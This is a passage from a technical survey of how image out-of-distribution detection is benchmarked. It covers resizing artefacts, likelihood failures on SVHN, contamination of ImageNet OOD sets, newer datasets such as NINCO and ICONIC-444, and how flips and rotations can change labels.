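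Cropped LSUN is the exception. Ahmed and Courville found that most of its images are patches of nearly uniform colour and texture. To a person, these are the most obviously foreign images in the benchmark, but their pixel values cluster in the middle of CIFAR-10's range, where the mixture assigns high probability. Another trivial rule, a threshold on the amount of edge in the image, detects them with an average precision of about 87.5%.

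For the last row of the table, Ahmed and Courville trained on nine CIFAR-10 classes, used the tenth as the foreign class, and repeated this for every class. All the images therefore come from one collection and were resized the same way. Foreign images make up a tenth of the test, so chance is 10%, and the mixture's 11.17% is barely above it. The maximum softmax probability averages 34.9%, well above chance but far from the figures on the usual pairs. It ranges from 14.1% when automobiles are held out to 49.1% when deer are. The automobile score is presumably low because a network trained on trucks will classify a car as a truck with high confidence.

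Ahmed and Courville recommend held-out classes as the default test because they think a detector should react to new objects, not to a change of camera or image compression. They allow that the usual dataset pairs may serve as a very preliminary check or help diagnose odd behaviour. That seems fair, since failing to tell a house number from a frog reveals a fault in the detector, but success may only mean that it is measuring contrast.

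The held-out-class test has only ten possible foreign classes, all animals or vehicles, and removing one changes the classifier as well as the test.

### Resizing traces in larger images

Shrinking images to 32 pixels is an extreme case, but the problem also occurs at ordinary resolutions. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) studied "Name That Dataset", a game in which a network must identify the dataset an image came from. The main version used 10,000 training images from each of three large collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, was right 84.2% of the time on images resized to 224 × 224 pixels, compared with 33.3% for chance.

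Such accuracy might mean that the collections show different things. Saleknia and Sabokrou suspected the resizing, because the collections have different typical resolutions and shrinking a large image leaves different traces from enlarging a small one. They tested this in several ways:

- They resized each image to 224 × 224 pixels and back to its original size, then took the difference from the original. The result is a residual image, which contains what the resizing changed. ConvNeXt V2 trained on residuals alone reached 88.46%, against 84.21% on the images themselves. Two networks of other designs also did better on residuals.
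- They generated meaningless textures at chosen resolutions and gave them to the network trained on real images. It assigned 808 of 1,000 textures made at 100 × 100 pixels to DataComp, where that size is common, and 510 of 1,000 made at 640 × 640 to CC.
- They shrank all images to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging them to 224 × 224, which should blur the traces of the original size. Accuracy dropped from 84.2% to 70.9%.

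The textures are the cleanest evidence because they contain no objects. A residual image still contains faint outlines, because resizing changes an image most at its edges, so the network may also have picked up some content. The intermediate step to 112 pixels also removes real detail along with the traces.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the images by features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and found that the groups matched the three collections only 47% of the time. They take this as a sign that the collections differ little in content. But a simple classifier trained on the same features reached 66.9% accuracy, so the features contain information about the source, though that information may not concern content.

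These networks were trained on labelled examples from every collection, while an OOD detector is usually trained only on its own dataset. The experiments therefore show only that the images contain usable traces. A separate test, such as the four interpolations, is needed to show that a given detector uses them.

### When house numbers look more likely than the training images

Some detectors use a generative model instead of a classifier. The model learns a probability density p(x) over images from the training set, and the detector can then flag images with low density, or likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this method can fail badly, since models trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 test images.

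Tack and colleagues list the resulting AUROC as 8.3% for both PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and Glow, which converts images into random noise by reversible steps. This is far worse than guessing, because the house number has the higher likelihood in about 92% of pairs. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would raise the 8.3% to 91.7%, but it would also lower PixelCNN++'s AUROC on resized ImageNet from 64.2% to 35.8%.

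Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that one distribution "sits inside" the other, as Ahmed and Courville put it when they use the same idea to explain cropped LSUN. SVHN's pixel values have a similar mean to CIFAR-10's but a lower variance. A single Gaussian shows why this matters. Suppose a model has learned mean μ and variance σ² for a pixel value, and the test data have mean m and variance s². The average log-likelihood of the test data is

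E[log p(x)] = −½ log(2πσ²) − (s² + (m − μ)²) / (2σ²).

If the means agree, the likelihood depends only on s² and rises as s² falls. The last term is −1/2 for data with the training variance and −1/8 for data with half the training standard deviation, a gain of 3/8 per value. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the gains would add up to 1,152 if the values were independent. The most likely image under this model would be a uniform square in the average colour, which does not occur in the training set.

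High likelihood is therefore not the same as being typical of the training data. One remedy, a typicality test, also flags images whose likelihood is too high, much as the smoothness score flags images that are too smooth. Two others correct the likelihood itself:

- The likelihood ratio compares the model with a second one trained on deliberately perturbed images, which learns mostly background statistics. The idea is that backgrounds dominate the likelihood and should cancel out. With PixelCNN++, it raises the AUROC on SVHN to 91.2%.
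- Input complexity starts from the observation that simple images receive high likelihoods. It measures simplicity by how small a file a standard compression program can make of the image, and adjusts the likelihood accordingly. It reaches 92.9% with PixelCNN++ and 95.0% with Glow.

The second correction works less well on other sets. With PixelCNN++ it lowers the AUROC on resized ImageNet from 64.2% to 58.9% and leaves CIFAR-100 at about 53%, near chance. The noise in the old ImageNet files makes them hard to compress, so a correction that makes complex images seem less anomalous may do the same for these. Methods developed to solve the SVHN problem may work partly because SVHN images are smooth.

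### Rankings that change with the pair

If pairs differ this much in the cues they offer, the best detector on one pair may not be the best on another. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) tested this with three training sets and seven out-of-distribution sets. It excluded pairs with heavy class overlap, leaving 16, and used a ResNet-34 throughout.

Besides the maximum softmax probability they tested ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. ODIN divides the classifier's raw outputs by a large number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function, and can also shift every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the highest probability. The Mahalanobis detector works on the network's internal features h(x). It computes the distance to the centre μᵢ of each class,

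(h(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μᵢ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix that describes how the features vary together, and uses the smallest distance as its score. The table shows five of the pairs, with fixed settings for all methods.

| Training set | Foreign set | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 89.7 |
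| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 74.3 | 67.6 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.7 | 81.2 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 |

With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the Mahalanobis detector does 7 points better than the softmax score on SVHN but 3 points worse on CIFAR-10. The table also shows that images less like the training set are not always easier to detect. All three methods separate celebrity faces from CIFAR-10 less well than they separate CIFAR-100 from it, even though CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles.

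The Mahalanobis detector beats ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs. Six of those wins come from the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet files that Liang and colleagues released, which have the resizing fault. On the other ten pairs, Mahalanobis wins six and ODIN wins four. It is not known whether Mahalanobis would still win on the six faulty pairs if the images were resized correctly, and for now those wins are weak evidence for the method.

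Tajwar and colleagues built two small two-dimensional examples to show that such reversals don't depend on implementation details. In the first, two training classes cluster around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the out-of-distribution points lie around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier becomes more confident as points move away from its boundary, so it is most confident about the out-of-distribution points, and the softmax score has an AUROC of 0%. Using the distance to the nearest training point as the score gives 100%. In the second, the out-of-distribution points lie between the classes, near the boundary, with a few stray training points close to them. Here the softmax score has an AUROC of 100%, and the nearest-point distance has 32.5%.

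The amount of training data also changes how the detectors rank. When Tajwar and colleagues kept only a tenth of each training set, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 3 pairs instead of 12. They attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, however, the Mahalanobis detector scored 89.7% with the reduced training set and ODIN 55.5%. Testing on this pair alone would have led to the opposite conclusion from the one most pairs support.

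Scores for the same method also vary between papers. For the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Tajwar and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.0%, Anirudh and Thiagarajan 91.9% and Tack and colleagues 88.6%, each with a different network. The three methods in the table above differ by less than a point on this pair, so the choice of network matters far more than the choice among these methods. CSI already reaches 99.8% without class labels, which leaves little room for improvement.

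Tuning can have a larger effect than any of this. ODIN's T and ε have no obvious correct values, and Tajwar and colleagues also report results when the foreign images are used to choose them. They tried 44 combinations for each dataset pair and kept the best. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data, this raised ODIN's AUROC on SVHN from 55.5% to 93.5%. Ahmed and Courville object to such tuning because an engineer seldom has examples of the images that a detector will have to reject. An AUROC from a cross-dataset pair is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states whether the settings were tuned on the foreign set.

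## ImageNet against images checked to contain none of its classes

Even CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, shares dogs, cats and frogs with TinyImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including hay, plates, poles and mushrooms, so a photograph of almost anything may contain one of them. An OOD set is contaminated when it contains training classes like these, and a detector tested on it is then penalized for accepting images that it should accept. Most of the OOD sets that researchers commonly used with ImageNet are contaminated, and builders of newer sets have tried several ways to avoid the problem.

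### How much of each set is contaminated

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein measured how often OOD test sets contain ImageNet objects in *In or Out?*. They checked 400 random images from each of eleven sets, one of them in two versions, and included objects in the background. They left out unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

| OOD set | Source of the images | Share showing an ImageNet class (%) |
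|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5 |
| Species | living things from the iNaturalist website | 57.0 |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21k | 53.4 |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21k | 41.6 |
| COOD | ImageNet-21k | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | ImageNet-21k | 32.1 |
| 360OpenSet | 360 classes of ImageNet's 2010 version | 26.9 |
| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21k | 20.2 |
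| Textures without four classes | 43 kinds of pattern | 20.0 |
| OpenImage-O | web photographs sorted by human labellers | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5 |

A sample of 400 leaves a margin of error of up to about five points, which is small beside most of these shares.

Some of the contamination comes from the choice of classes. Places has a class "hayfield", although hay is an ImageNet class, and the largest group in Species, fungi, mostly coincides with ImageNet's "mushroom". Bitterwolf and colleagues call this categorical contamination. In incidental contamination, the image's own class is not in ImageNet, but the photograph also happens to show an object from an ImageNet class, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky.

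Comparing class names does not catch incidental contamination. Earlier researchers had dropped four Textures classes that match ImageNet classes, such as "honeycombed", but this only reduced the contaminated share from 25.6% to 20.0%. Images in the remaining "striped" class, for instance, often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. Names can also mislead, as with the "police dog" class in ImageNet-21k, the larger collection behind five of the sets. That class has no formal link to any breed, but most of its pictures show German shepherds, which are also an ImageNet class.

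### Why contamination penalises better detectors most

Suppose a share c of an OOD set is contaminated. A detector accepts a share a of the contaminated images and a share f of the truly foreign ones. Its measured false positive rate is then

measured FPR = c × a + (1 − c) × f.

Only f, the fraction of truly foreign images that the detector accepts, measures real mistakes. A better network usually lowers f, but it also tends to raise a, the fraction of contaminated images accepted, because it recognises more objects that are small or half hidden. On Species, where c is 0.57, a detector with a = 0.9 and f = 0.2 would have a measured FPR of 60%. A worse one with a = 0.5 and f = 0.4 would have 46% and appear better. (These values of a and f are invented.) A detector that accepted 95% of the contaminated images in Species would have a measured FPR of 54% even if it never accepted a truly foreign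 one.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found test images that do contain ImageNet classes by comparing a Vision Transformer (ViT) with ResNet-50, an older and weaker network. One photograph shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. Pole is an ImageNet class, and the ViT recognised it with high confidence, but the test counted this as a false positive. ResNet-50 recognised nothing, which the test counted as a correct rejection.

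They then removed the contaminated images from the samples and tested the ViT again. On Species, the FPR@95 fell by 25.6 points with the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis detector. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent false positives on Species contained an ImageNet object.

These corrections depend on a strict definition, under which an image is OOD only if no training class is visible anywhere in it. Another photograph shows a flying fox, a large bat that ImageNet does not cover, with oranges in the background. The ViT recognised the oranges and ignored the bat. Accepting the image was correct under this definition, but an engineer who wants unknown animals flagged might disagree.

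### Building NINCO and ImageNet-OOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult OOD set requires looking at every picture, because an automatic filter would have to solve the same problem the set is meant to test. They checked every image in NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. Thirty-five of the classes come from Species and seven from Food-101, a dataset of dish photographs. The rest come from several smaller sources and from websites such as Flickr.

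They first checked whether each candidate class fell under any of the keywords that define an ImageNet class. The Sumatran orangutan failed because ImageNet's orangutan class lists the plain word "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species. The northern elephant seal passed because it does not fall under ImageNet's sea lion class. They then inspected every image themselves, with the ViT's five most likely ImageNet classes displayed beside it as a reminder. They deleted any image that was ambiguous, showed part of an ImageNet object, or lacked an object from the candidate class, such as a picture of animal tracks. The reminders may have made them more likely to notice objects that the ViT recognises than objects that it misses.

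The division into classes shows where a detector fails. The best combination on NINCO, a ViT with the Mahalanobis detector, wrongly accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels. The fur seals can be recognised, since a ViT trained on ImageNet-21k, which has a class for them, labelled 92% of them correctly.

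Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky released a larger set, ImageNet-OOD, in the same year. It has about 31,800 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21k, and they also inspected every image. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) object in *ICONIC-444* that many modern networks train on ImageNet-21k before ImageNet, so these networks may already have trained on similar pictures, which would inflate their results. The objection is reasonable, but the effect may be small. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this earlier training did not help substantially more with the NINCO classes that ImageNet-21k contains than with the others.

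### Near-OOD and far-OOD

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has the most systematic division of OOD sets into near and far. It is a collection of benchmarks and code for comparing detectors under the same conditions, and it includes separate OOD images for tuning, with classes that do not appear in the test.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by content. The near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, show objects. The far-OOD sets, MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365, show digits, patterns and scenes. They removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlap with CIFAR's classes.

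ImageNet's classes are too varied to divide the test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by content, so Zhang and colleagues divided them by how well existing detectors performed. They classified SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD, and iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD. The claim that near-OOD is harder is therefore partly true by definition for ImageNet. Contamination may also have affected the division, since about 42% of SSB-hard images show ImageNet classes, which makes the set look harder than it is.

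The order of difficulty can change with a newer network. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested EVA02-L, a large image classifier, with 21 detectors. The lowest FPR@95 was 21.2% on Textures, a far-OOD set, and 16.9% on NINCO, a near-OOD set. The best AUROCs gave the same order. Contamination in Textures probably explains at least part of this.

*Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023) found a similar reversal with CIFAR-100 as the training set and the near and far sets of OpenOOD's first version. Seven of the 13 existing methods it compared had a higher AUROC on the near sets than on the far sets. The table shows five of the 13 methods.

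| AUROC (%), trained on CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.1 | 77.6 |
| Energy | 71.3 | 68.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.9 | 82.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 51.4 | 70.1 |
| Gram matrices | 55.4 | 72.7 |

The reversals are small, at most about three points. Detectors that compare an image's internal features with those of the training images, as the last three do, perform better on more distant OOD sets, while detectors that use only the classifier's output often don't. How distant an OOD set is therefore depends partly on the detector. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that the field lacks a formal definition of this distance and propose using perturbation strength instead.

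Feature-based detectors can also fail on images very unlike the training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 networks on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, such as plain black, white or grey, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis detector failed several tests on at least 21 of the networks. With ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, it accepted every black image, which a camera with a covered lens would produce.

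### Full-spectrum detection and the opposite view

A detector should reject near-OOD and far-OOD images. The full-spectrum setting also makes it harder to recognize the images the detector should accept, because it adds covariate-shifted images of the training classes to the ID test images. If dogs are a training class, for example, the detector has to accept both a blurred photograph and a cartoon of a dog.

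Yang and colleagues, who introduced the setting in 2022, argue that rejecting such images contradicts machine learning's main aim of generalising beyond the training data. In their digits benchmark, a detector for an MNIST classifier must accept SVHN's colour photographs of digits but reject both grey pictures of clothing and colour pictures from CIFAR-10, so it can't rely on colour alone. In their objects benchmark, the detector must accept CIFAR-10-C, a set of perturbed copies of CIFAR-10's test images, but reject CIFAR-100-C, so it can't rely on noise or blur either. In a third benchmark, a classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source, and the detector must accept chest X-rays from other hospitals but reject X-rays of bones.

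The energy score failed to separate the groups in the digits benchmark. Yang and colleagues therefore tried to remove the influence of style from the score. They estimate the density p(x) of an image's high-level features, which reflect both content and style, and the density p(xₙ) of simple statistics from the network's first layer, which mostly reflect style. The score is

log p(x) − log p(xₙ).

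If content and style are independent, the style terms cancel and only the content remains. Independence is a doubtful assumption for natural images, since a photograph of a ship usually has a blue background.

Zhang and colleagues extended the setting to ImageNet and found it a serious challenge for all current methods. One reason is that shifted ID images tend to get lower scores than ordinary ones, so a detector needs a lower threshold to accept 95% of all ID images, and it then accepts more OOD images too.

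Other researchers count the same images as OOD. Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, use CIFAR-10-C as a set that a detector should recognise as foreign. They want a classifier's uncertainty to grow with an image's distance from the training data, and they expect it to react to small distances as well. Their method estimates how densely the training images occupy the region around a test image's features, and rescales this density to a number s between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the classifier's raw outputs zᵢ by s:

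pᵢ = exp(s × zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s × zⱼ).

For an image in a dense region, s is near 1 and the probabilities are the usual ones. Far from the training data, s is near 0 and every class gets the same probability.

Yoon and Kim report the area under the precision-recall curve, for which chance is again about 50%. Averaged over 19 perturbations, their method scored 57.9% at CIFAR-10-C's lowest severity level and 77.7% at its highest. The maximum softmax probability scored 56.4% and 75.0%. In a full-spectrum test, this rise would count against a detector, because the ideal detector in that test treats perturbed and clean images alike.

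If the goal is failure detection, a detector should accept the blurred dog images that the classifier still labels correctly and reject the others. Each position is therefore right about some of the images. Neither detection score shows how many images are in each group, so a researcher also needs the classifier's accuracy at each severity level.

### ICONIC-444: separating the classes before taking the pictures

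Krumpl and colleagues avoided contamination by controlling how the images were taken. ICONIC-444, which they released in January 2026, contains 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of small object, mostly foods such as nuts, grains and pasta. A prototype industrial sorting machine dropped the objects one by one past a camera, against a constant blue background, and photographed each object only once. The operators ran one class at a time and cleaned the machine between runs. The team then filtered out images of dust and touching objects, and used classifiers to flag suspicious images for inspection.

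Krumpl and colleagues defined four classification tasks, ranging from seven almond products to 324 kinds of food. Near-OOD images show foods outside the task, and far-OOD images show things like glass and stones from the same machine. "Extreme" images come from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures, and synthetic ones imitate faults such as a broken camera. They tested 22 detectors, and the table gives the average FPR@95 of five of them over the four tasks and two networks.

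| FPR@95 (%) | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 68.8 | 60.7 | 57.2 | 62.4 |
| Energy | 59.8 | 48.6 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2 | 36.9 | 20.4 | 23.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8 | 33.6 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| Gram matrices | 35.7 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The energy score accepted more of the extreme images than of the far ones, so greater distance again did not help an output-based detector. The Gram-matrix detector's perfect result on the extreme images is somewhat suspect because these images come from other datasets and lack the training images' constant blue background. A detector could therefore reject them without regard to the objects they show. The near and far images have the same camera, lighting and background as the training images, so results on them are more informative. Even the Gram-matrix detector accepted 90.6% of the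 wood pellets in the almond task.

Krumpl and colleagues also argue that 5% of good produce is too much for a food sorter to throw away. They therefore report the FPR at a threshold that accepts 99% of the ID images, which raises the Gram-matrix detector's FPR on near-OOD images from 35.7% to 54.6%. All this control makes the dataset's subject narrow. Results on small objects against a blue background are weak evidence of how a detector would perform on street scenes, and some detectors that do well on ImageNet do badly on this dataset.

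### When the foreign class stays in the training data

Another way to get near-OOD images is to hold out classes from the training set, as Ahmed and Courville did with CIFAR-10. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes what happens when a researcher forgets to remove a held-out class from the training data.

While testing a detector on a collection of scanned documents, Balachandran chose memos as the out-of-distribution class and got an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance. The classifier had been trained on memos, and the detector had used them as examples of in-distribution data. The detector therefore correctly rated them as familiar, but the test counted this as an error. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

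Ordinary contamination means the OOD set contains training classes by accident, whereas in this class-split leakage the whole foreign class is a training class. A simple classifier trained with labels can then separate the foreign class almost perfectly, while detectors without labels do unusually badly. Balachandran's rule flags this leakage if the labelled classifier has an AUROC of at least 95% and the better of two ordinary detectors stays below 65%.

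He tested the rule on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two kinds of network, and it detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks. He then kept each network but removed the foreign class from the detector's fitting data. The best detector's AUROC rose from 25–78% to 81–100%, and the rule flagged no leak. Since each network was unchanged, the difference must come from the fitting data.

Balachandran also applied the rule to 24 standard cross-dataset pairs. It flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. He considers this a false alarm, because the two sets are so similar that detection is hard even without a leak. Ordinary cross-dataset pairs should not have this fault, since they do not put the OOD images into the fitting data, but he did not test the large ImageNet sets.

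### OOD images inside ImageNet's own validation set

All the ImageNet sets above take their OOD images from other sources, so a detector may respond to differences in collection method. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this by looking for mistakes in ImageNet itself. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 images in the validation set, which researchers normally use as the ID test set. Its annotators could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes, and marked 474 of these as "no ImageNet-1k class" and the rest as "uncertain".

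Rozumnyi and colleagues examined each of the 2,597 images in three stages:

1. Two annotators judged every image independently. They had a description by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and two lists of ImageNet classes that someone might confuse with the object.
2. If the two agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they kept the image only if all three could agree.

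An image counted as OOD only if the annotators could name the object and no ImageNet class was visible. One such image shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. The annotators found that 655 images qualified, 962 showed an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that ReImageNet had placed outside ImageNet, they found a valid ImageNet object in 197.

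Rozumnyi and colleagues described Fi-ImageNet-1k, a set of 655 images from 522 classes, in September 2026. For each set, the table gives the best result of the 21 detectors, all with EVA02-L.

| OOD set | Images | FPR@95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned samples from *In or Out?* | 2,715 | 12.2 | 97.4 |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9 | 96.7 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8 | 96.2 |
| Species, not cleaned | 10,000 | 40.2 | 88.4 |
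| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0 | 84.2 |

Neither the small number of images nor the choice of network explains the gap. With 655 images, the margin of error on 65.0% is a little under four points, and the best of eight image classifiers still had an FPR@95 of 64.4%.

Much of the difficulty comes from how the images were selected. Each had already misled the people who first checked ImageNet's labels, and 358 show a close relative of the originally labeled class, such as another breed or species. The 65% is therefore an error rate on unusually confusing images, and a classifier in use would presumably also meet easier ones. The training photographs may contain the same kind of labeling error. If some of them show Denison barbs labeled "electric ray", a network that accepts another Denison barb is applying what it learned from them.

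Vision-language models, which compare a picture with written labels, offer some evidence on what is missing. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave such models the names of extra, foreign classes and scored each image by

ID similarity / (ID similarity + foreign similarity),

where each term adds up the picture's similarity to all the labels of that kind. With about 19,600 foreign names that a language model had suggested, the best vision-language model reached an FPR@95 of 51.3%. With the 522 correct names, it reached 6.0%. No detector in use would have that list, but the result means that the model can tell most of these objects from ImageNet's classes once it has the right words for them.

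## Flipped and rotated images: when the perturbation changes the label

Researchers can perturb the ordinary test images instead of checking thousands of images from a new source. Flips and rotations are among the simplest perturbations because they mostly move pixels. However, they can change the correct label. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, and a test that keeps the old label counts "9" as an error.

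### What a flip changes

With the origin at the centre of the image, u measured to the right and v upwards, a horizontal flip moves the pixel at (u, v) to (−u, v), and a vertical flip moves it to (u, −v). Pixel values don't change, and repeating the same flip restores the original image. A flip has no adjustable strength, so each type gives a single accuracy figure rather than a curve of accuracy against strength.

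In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how much mirroring changes photographs. Using 700,000 Instagram photographs of people, they trained a network to tell originals from mirrored copies. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Some of the cues it used came from JPEG compression, which works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, starting at the top left. Any incomplete blocks therefore lie along the right and bottom edges, and mirroring moves those on the right to the left.

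With random crops, which make such edge clues less useful, accuracy fell to 80%. A network trained on photographs without text reached 74%. The remaining clues included shirt collars, which usually button on a particular side, and guitars, which most players hold the same way. On another photo collection, F100M, these networks scored only 55% to 59%. Mirroring therefore seems to change many photographs only slightly, although networks trained on Instagram pictures may miss clues in other pictures.

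Cropping does not remove every trace of processing. A processing step J preserves mirror symmetry if applying it before or after the flip T gives the same image, so that J(T(x)) = T(J(x)). Lin and colleagues found that JPEG compression does not preserve it, and neither does demosaicing, the step in which a camera reconstructs full colour from a sensor that records one colour per pixel. Random cropping hides the traces of either step alone, but not of the two combined. A detector could therefore flag a mirrored photograph from these traces rather than from its content, much as some detectors responded to the resizing faults in LSUN.

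### What a rotation does to the pixels

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, use the standard formula for a rotation by an angle θ around the centre:

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ, v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ

At 90 degrees the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the pixel at (u, v) moves to (−v, u). In a square image this is exactly the position of another pixel, so rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees lose no image information.

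At 45 degrees, the sine and cosine are both about 0.707. In a 32 × 32 image, the formula moves the centre of the top right pixel from (15.5, 15.5) to (0, 21.9). The top row is at v = 15.5, so this pixel ends up about six rows above the image and is lost. To fill the new image, software usually calculates where each of its pixels came from in the original. The new top right pixel would have come from (21.9, 0), which is outside the original, so the software typically makes it black. At this angle, about 17% of the new image is empty, and the same share of the original is missing.

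Most of the other new pixels come from positions between the original pixels. For example, the new pixel at (0.5, 0.5) comes from (0.707, 0), which lies among four original pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes about 40% of its value from each of the two nearest and 10% from each of the other two, which slightly blurs the image.

A test at 45 degrees thus changes the orientation, the corners and the sharpness together. Researchers have dealt with the artefacts in several ways:

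- Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, cover everything outside a circle before an image enters the network, because the corners would otherwise reveal any rotation that is not a multiple of 90 degrees. The mask doesn't affect interpolation, which they suspected of disturbing some measurements inside their networks.
- Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, use only 90, 180 and 270 degrees to avoid interpolation. They give up small tilts, but quarter turns do occur in practice. Phones often store a photograph sideways with an instruction to turn it, and some software ignores the instruction.
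- Engstrom and colleagues repeated some tests with each image on a larger black canvas, so that no part of it left the frame. The tilted edge of the picture is still visible on such a canvas.

Another check is to rotate each image by 45 degrees and back, which leaves it upright but blurred and missing its corners. Any loss of accuracy must then come from these artefacts.

The order of rotation and normalisation also matters. MNIST's background is black, so corners filled with black blend in. But if the images are normalised first and the corners are then filled with zeros, zero stands for the training set's average brightness, and every rotated digit gets four dark grey triangles.

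### Digits, cars and words

Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025), in *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, sorted the flipped MNIST digits by what a reader would see.

| Original digit | After a horizontal flip | After a vertical flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 8 | same digit | same digit |
| 3 | illegible | same digit |
| 4, 6, 7, 9 | illegible | illegible |
| 2, 5 | the other of the two | the other of the two |

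Flipped 2s and 5s have been called "imposters". MNIST has about 1,000 test images of each digit. If a builder flips them all vertically and keeps the labels, a perfect reader would score only about 40%, because another 20% of the images have become different digits and the remaining 40% have no right answer. With a horizontal flip, a perfect reader would score about 30%. An accuracy that seems very low may therefore be close to the best possible result.

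Results for single flips don't carry over to rotations. Rotating an image by 180 degrees is the same as flipping it horizontally and then vertically, so a 2 becomes a 5 and then a 2 again. Either flip alone makes a 6 illegible, but the two together turn it into a 9.

Kvinge and colleagues trained and tested networks on MNIST digits rotated by random angles. They excluded the digit 9 because its similarity to an upside-down 6 lowers accuracy. Their networks reached more than 98% accuracy on the remaining digits, so rotation is not hard for a network trained on it, but the test no longer covers one of the ten digits. Test builders who want to keep all ten can limit the angle instead, as Engstrom and colleagues did by staying within 30 degrees of upright.

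Photographs of objects cause fewer problems. A mirrored car is still a car, even though its steering wheel has changed sides. An upside-down car is also still a car, but the image is less realistic because cars are rarely photographed that way. Schreyer and colleagues found no imposters among their altered CIFAR-10 images.

Whether a flip or rotation changes the label depends on the classes as well as the picture. A mirrored street sign still belongs to the class "street sign", even though its lettering is unreadable. But if the classes are letters, a mirrored "b" becomes a "d", and if they are types of traffic sign, a mirrored left-turn arrow becomes a right-turn arrow. Test-set builders therefore need to check each combination of perturbation and class.

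### Flips the classifier has already practised

Even a flip that preserves the label may not be a distribution shift, because the classifier may have trained on flipped images. Developers often alter training images at random to add variety, a practice called data augmentation. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes random crops and random horizontal flips as standard augmentation for CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues note that many ImageNet classifiers also train on random horizontal flips.

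Suppose p(x) is the distribution of the original images and each training image has a 50% chance of a horizontal flip T. The network then trains on images from

q(x) = ½ p(x) + ½ p(T(x)).

Since two flips cancel, q(T(x)) = q(x). A mirrored test image is exactly as probable under the training distribution as the original, so it is not out of distribution for this network. Testing on it mainly shows whether the augmentation worked. A vertical flip is different because the standard recipe doesn't include it, and the training set contains many trucks facing left or right but hardly any upside down.

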